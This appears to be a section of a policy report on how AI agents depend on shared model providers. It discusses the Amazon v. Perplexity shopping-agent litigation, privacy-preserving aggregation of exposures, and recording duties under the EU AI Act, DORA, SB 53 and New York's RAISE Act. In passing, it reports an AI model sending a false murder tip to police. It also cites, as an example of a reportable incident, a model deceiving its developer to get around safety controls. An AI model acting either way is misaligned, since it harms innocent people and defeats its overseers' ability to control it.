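Perplexity argued that the agent acts for its user, with that user's permissions. A post quoted in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) reads, "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." Perplexity also said Amazon cared more about showing customers advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easier (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). An agent can ignore the advertisements.

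Perplexity had some reason to expect Amazon to exclude it. In August 2025, Amazon updated the file that tells bots which pages to avoid, to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land. Amazon was also testing its own agent, which buys from other companies' websites. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* adds that other small browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, often copy Chrome's user-agent string because websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Under Amazon's reasoning, a website could also forbid ad blockers and sue the maker of a browser with one built in.

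Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to temporarily stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon. The judge saw strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order and then lifted it on 4 August.

The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The judges therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was "accessing" Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the anti-hacking law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges. But they limited the ruling to the facts before them and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

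Amazon has since turned to those terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the day before, saying that Muse also fails to identify itself. Amazon's spokesperson compared such agents to online travel agencies, which Amazon believes must respect an airline's decision not to take part. As of late September, the case was back in the district court, which had not ruled on the new complaint.

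Perplexity could avoid this dispute and still help map dependencies by reporting only monthly totals of its agent's purchases at each large shop. Amazon couldn't use those totals to pick out and block individual visits. The totals also wouldn't help Amazon stop a hijacked agent, because Amazon would have to recognise the agent during its visit.

### Who can afford to be certified?

If shops and payment companies admitted only certified agents, large deployers could gain at the expense of small ones. Suppose certification costs €50,000 a year. An agency with a million bookings a year would pay €0.05 per booking, while a hotel with a thousand would pay €50. Large deployers might therefore welcome strict rules. A shop with its own agent would also have a reason to set standards that its competitors' agents fail.

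Educated Guesswork raises a similar objection to websites using attestation to check a visitor's software, because the sites could then refuse the browser a person has chosen. Chan and colleagues suggest providing free tools and limiting requirements to the riskiest services, which would reduce the burden on small deployers. It would also help if the certifier didn't sell agents.

### Adding up exposures without revealing them

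Companies that won't disclose their own exposures can still calculate their combined total. Abbe and colleagues show how to do this without anyone, even a regulator, collecting the individual figures. Each company splits its figure into random shares that are meaningless on their own.

Suppose the agency, the airline and a hotel chain want to know how much revenue they would lose in total in a day without ModelCo. The true figures, in thousands of euros, are 120, 300 and 80. The companies agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,645 becomes 645.

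1. The agency picks two random numbers, sends 450 to the airline and 830 to the hotel chain, and keeps 840. The three shares add up to 2,120, which becomes 120.
2. The other two companies split their figures in the same way.
3. Each company adds up the three shares it now holds and publishes the result.

| | Held by the agency | Held by the airline | Held by the hotel chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the agency's 120 | 840 | 450 | 830 |
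| Shares of the airline's 300 | 710 | 325 | 265 |
| Shares of the hotel chain's 80 | 95 | 640 | 345 |
| Published sum, last three digits | 645 | 415 | 440 |

The published numbers add up to 1,500, and keeping only the last three digits gives 500, the correct total. Whatever a company's exposure, its published number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so no one can infer the exposure from that number alone. The method works as long as the true total is below 1,000, and companies with larger figures can agree to keep more digits.

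Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the method on the property loans of three large US banks, using public data from 1986 to 2010, and expect it to be very fast even with several thousand participants. Running the method again on the squares of the figures gives a measure of concentration. Here the squares add up to 110,800, and dividing that by the square of the total (250,000) gives about 0.44. The result would be 0.33 if the three exposures were equal and 1 if a single company had all the exposure.

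An exact total still reveals some information by subtraction, as the count that included the guesthouse did. The agency can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the other two companies have 380 between them. If those two share their figures with each other, they can work out the agency's figure exactly.

The method also can't detect false figures. If the hotel chain enters zero, the total is 420, which looks as plausible as the true one. Abbe and colleagues would rely on the usual audits and penalties, and argue that companies have little reason to lie when nobody sees their figures. That seems too optimistic, since that secrecy also makes a lie harder to spot.

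The larger problem for mapping dependencies is that a total doesn't show how the companies are connected to ModelCo. The three companies might each call ModelCo directly, or all reach it through one booking tool. The total is 500 either way, so it doesn't show where a fallback would help most. It also leaves out many indirect exposures, because companies can enter only the ones they know about.

### Who could hold the full map?

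To find indirect dependencies, someone generally has to see the individual links. Companies could file them confidentially with a regulator, as they do with derivatives. But a company may be reluctant to report a weakness to an authority that can fine it, and might prefer a trusted third party with no power to punish. That third party could warn the agency that one of its suppliers uses the same model provider as it does, without naming the supplier. This would protect the airline's secret only if the warning could apply to several of the agency's suppliers.

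Delaying publication would ease concerns about rivals more than concerns about attackers. A rival gains little from last year's volumes, but an attacker could still use an old map of companies' suppliers if most companies had kept the same ones.

A publisher could also release only totals that cover a minimum number of companies, such as ten, but this gives weak protection when one company dominates. In the example, the airline accounts for 60% of the total, so the agency's upper estimate of 380 is not far from the airline's true figure of 300.

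Separate figures for each company are riskier, even if they don't name the company's partners. *When Do Differentially Private Inputs Protect Graph Shift Operators?* (2026) considers firms whose quarterly figures come from a known formula applied to a secret network of financial positions. An observer could use the figures to test whether two firms have an undeclared position with each other. The paper calculates a limit on how well any such test can work when the published figures include suitable randomness. For a given pair of firms, the protection is weaker if the hidden position is larger.

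A reporting threshold would spare small companies the cost of filing. If 20 large companies handled 90% of bookings, exempting the rest would leave out only 10% of bookings, but it could miss a tool that hundreds of small hotels use and no large company does.

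## What must be recorded by law, and who may read it?

A law can make companies keep or hand over records that they would rather not share. The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs. California requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Another EU law already makes financial firms report who their technology suppliers are, and it is the only one of these laws designed to show who depends on whom.

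### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or scoring people's credit. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices, that use AI as a safety component. The travel agency's booking agent fits neither group, so the Act doesn't require it to keep logs.

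Suppose the airline also has an agent that shortlists applicants for cabin crew jobs. It buys the agent from a software company, HireCo, and the agent runs on ModelCo's model. This agent would almost certainly be high-risk. *Article 12* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

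The Act mostly lets developers decide which events meet that description. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result, but they need not identify a supplier.

HireCo and the airline must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. HireCo's duty is in Article 19, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the airline's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months would be long enough for many complaints from rejected applicants, but too short to reveal the gradual bias in Chan and colleagues' hiring example. The Act also requires the period to be "appropriate to the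 intended purpose", which might justify keeping hiring logs longer, but it doesn't specify how much longer.

### When the logging rules start

Logging was due to become compulsory for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

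Older systems may be exempt from the rules for longer. If HireCo starts selling its agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, and agents change often, so the exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

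### Who can ask for the logs

A national authority can demand the logs from HireCo if it gives reasons, and must then keep them confidential. The airline must also cooperate with the authority. An equality body that suspected discrimination would go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That regulator would obtain the documents from the company if necessary.

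The amended Act gives the EU's AI Office its own powers over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If ModelCo sold a hiring agent, the Office could inspect ModelCo's premises, copy its records and order it to preserve data. But the Office may use what it collects only for the Act's purposes, so it probably could not build a general map of suppliers. The Act gives the airline's business partners no right to see the logs.

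These logs can help explain why the agent rejected someone, but combining them won't show how agents across the ecosystem are connected. Each log covers one system, and Article 12 doesn't require an ID shared with other companies' records. It also doesn't require ModelCo to log its side of the calls, because HireCo put the high-risk system on the market. Authorities request logs case by case rather than collecting them routinely.

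HireCo's technical documentation would be more useful for mapping. It has to describe any pre-trained systems from other companies that HireCo used, and how the agent interacts with other AI systems. HireCo must keep it available to authorities for ten years. An authority that gathered this documentation from every developer of high-risk systems could see which developers had built on ModelCo, but not how heavily customers relied on those developers. The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, much of it public, but the entries have no field for the underlying model.

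*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs aren't enough even for the Act's own purposes. They tend to cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. If a recruiter approves every shortlist without opening it, the log may show only approvals and no fault. The paper proposes recording delegation and oversight as well. Those records would help an investigator at the airline, but they would still cover only one workflow.

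### A register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes much closer to a map. It covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms in the EU. Each must keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) and, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, submit it at least once a year.

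As a payment company, PayCo would have to file a register. Suppose it uses FraudCo's agent to check for fraud, the agent runs on ModelCo's model, and ModelCo rents its computers from a data centre. PayCo would give FraudCo rank 1 in the register, ModelCo rank 2 and the data centre rank 3. The register also records who receives each subcontracted service, so a supervisor can reconstruct the chain. If a bank's register lists ModelCo at rank 1, the supervisor can see that PayCo and the bank share a supplier, even if PayCo has never dealt with ModelCo.

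The firm must list all its direct ICT suppliers, but only those subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical or important function. If PayCo used a similar product just to draft marketing emails, it would have to report the product's seller but not the model provider behind it. PayCo also depends on FraudCo to tell it who the subcontractors are.

The register asks for several of the facts that an analyst can't learn from agents' calls.

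| What a map of exposures needs | What the register asks for |
|---|---|
| Who supplies whom | An identifier for each company, and the supplier's rank in the chain |
| Whether work can continue without the supplier | The function that the service supports, and whether it is critical |
| The fallback | Whether the firm has identified an alternative supplier, and which one |
| How long the firm can wait | The target time for restoring the function |
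| What the firm would lose | A rating of the impact if the service stopped |
| How much extra work the fallback could take on | Nothing |

The entries are the firms' own judgements, and the register doesn't show what an alternative supplier runs on unless the firm already has a contract with that supplier. PayCo could therefore name a fallback supplier that also relies on ModelCo.

### How good were the first registers?

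Firms found the registers hard to complete. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets held a trial in 2024 with 1,039 firms. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that 947 of their registers could be analysed and only 6.5% of those passed every quality check. Half of the rest came close, failing fewer than five checks. Missing mandatory information made up 86% of the errors.

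That trial probably makes the data look worse than they later became, because firms could leave mandatory fields blank. But problems continued into 2025. National authorities had to send the first official registers to the EU authorities by 30 April. Two weeks before that deadline, the European Banking Authority's *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025) described faults in test submissions that often meant asking firms for a new version. Derivatives reporting had similar problems and took years to improve.

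The registers were still good enough for their first big task. DORA lets the EU authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they began with the data in the registers and then assessed how critical each supplier was. The law has four criteria:

- how far a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
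- how important its customers are to the financial system
- how much they rely on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

The authorities published a list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and sellers of specialised financial technology. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

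This is an easy test of the data, since anyone familiar with the industry could have guessed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be on the list. A harder test would be whether the registers can reveal an obscure company that many firms rely on through subcontractors, like tool T in the earlier example. Blank fields could easily hide such a company.

The public can read the list of critical suppliers but not the registers. PayCo can find out that Amazon is critical to the financial system, but not whether the bank it would turn to in an emergency also depends on ModelCo.

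### Do model providers and agents appear in it?

A bank that buys access to a model directly would normally have to report the model provider, because DORA defines ICT services broadly. But the standard list of service types has no category for AI, so one bank might report a provider as software and another might report the same provider as data analysis. A supervisor could search for a particular provider by its identifier, but couldn't find all the banks' AI suppliers by searching by service type.

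The register also has no field for agents. It shows that PayCo buys a service from FraudCo, but not that the service is an agent or which model version it uses. If a bank builds an agent on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, there may be no AI supplier to report.

None of the 19 critical suppliers is a specialist model developer, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all provide AI models through their clouds. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a discussion of DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated AI developers could also come under direct supervision. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this to banks' growing dependence on AI. The officials did not announce any designations.

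Even if the register included every model provider, it would cover little of the Lisbon booking. Supervisors could follow the chain behind PayCo, but the travel agency and the airline aren't financial firms, so neither has to report that it uses ModelCo. The register would also omit the agency's dependence on the airline's agent.

### The Financial Stability Board's data gaps

Many financial authorities outside the EU have less information about AI use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other economies. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that most authorities were at an early stage of tracking AI and relied heavily on surveys and conversations with firms.

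The Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that authorities had trouble judging which AI services were critical to a firm, and lacked common definitions and comparable data. For example, a bank that counts every spam filter as AI will report far more AI use than one that counts only language models. The FSB suggested indicators for tracking how much firms depend on outside suppliers and how concentrated those suppliers are. The FSB can't compel firms to provide the data, so national authorities would have to collect it.

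Surveys were still an important source a year later. The European Central Bank drew partly on them for a paper published on 18 November 2026, which warned that reliance on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that firms can share a risk through the same technology even if they use it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. This matters for the design of a register, because a supervisor who compared only firms' fraud systems would miss the shared risk.

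### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

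These laws are meant for disasters and near-disasters. Under SB 53, a critical incident could be a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, or a model greatly increasing the risk of a catastrophe by deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly wouldn't qualify, and neither would the overlapping outages of September 2026.

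An incident report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's own internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to list the customers affected, so Californian officials can learn about an incident at ModelCo without learning that the agency and the airline both depend on ModelCo. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly summary of the reports, but with the details anonymised and combined.

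Incident reports are much cheaper than continuous records and expose far less about customers, but the developer has to notice the problem first. Anthropic didn't find the police tip for ten weeks, and a deadline that runs from discovery wouldn't have made it look sooner. A year without incidents also produces no reports, even though that is when companies could most easily fix a shared dependency.

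### Must an agent identify itself?

Some laws require AI to identify itself to people. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers of systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the agency's agent telephoned the airline's help desk, the clerk should learn that the caller was an AI. California has had a narrower rule since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote.

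Other rules cover what AI produces. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The amended Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, including hidden ones that identify the service provider. But these marks and labels don't cover actions such as payments.

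None of these rules requires the agency's agent to give the airline's software a unique identifier, and no general law in the EU or the United States appears to do so yet. NIST's work on agent identity is guidance. Even fewer obligations apply to the customer's personal assistant, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers.

| Regime | Who records | What they record | Who can read it | Can readers see links between firms? |
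|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs, from December 2027 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events in one system | The companies that hold the logs; authorities on request | Rarely, and only within one case |
| DORA register | EU financial firms | ICT contracts, important subcontractors, alternatives | Financial supervisors | Yes, but only behind financial firms |
| FSB monitoring | National financial authorities | Survey answers and other data on AI use | Those authorities; the public sees general findings | Only in part |
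| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | Californian officials; the public sees an anonymised summary | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | New York officials | No |
| AI Act disclosure and marking | Developers of systems that talk to people or generate content | That a person is dealing with AI, or that content is AI-made | Whoever deals with the system or receives the content | No |
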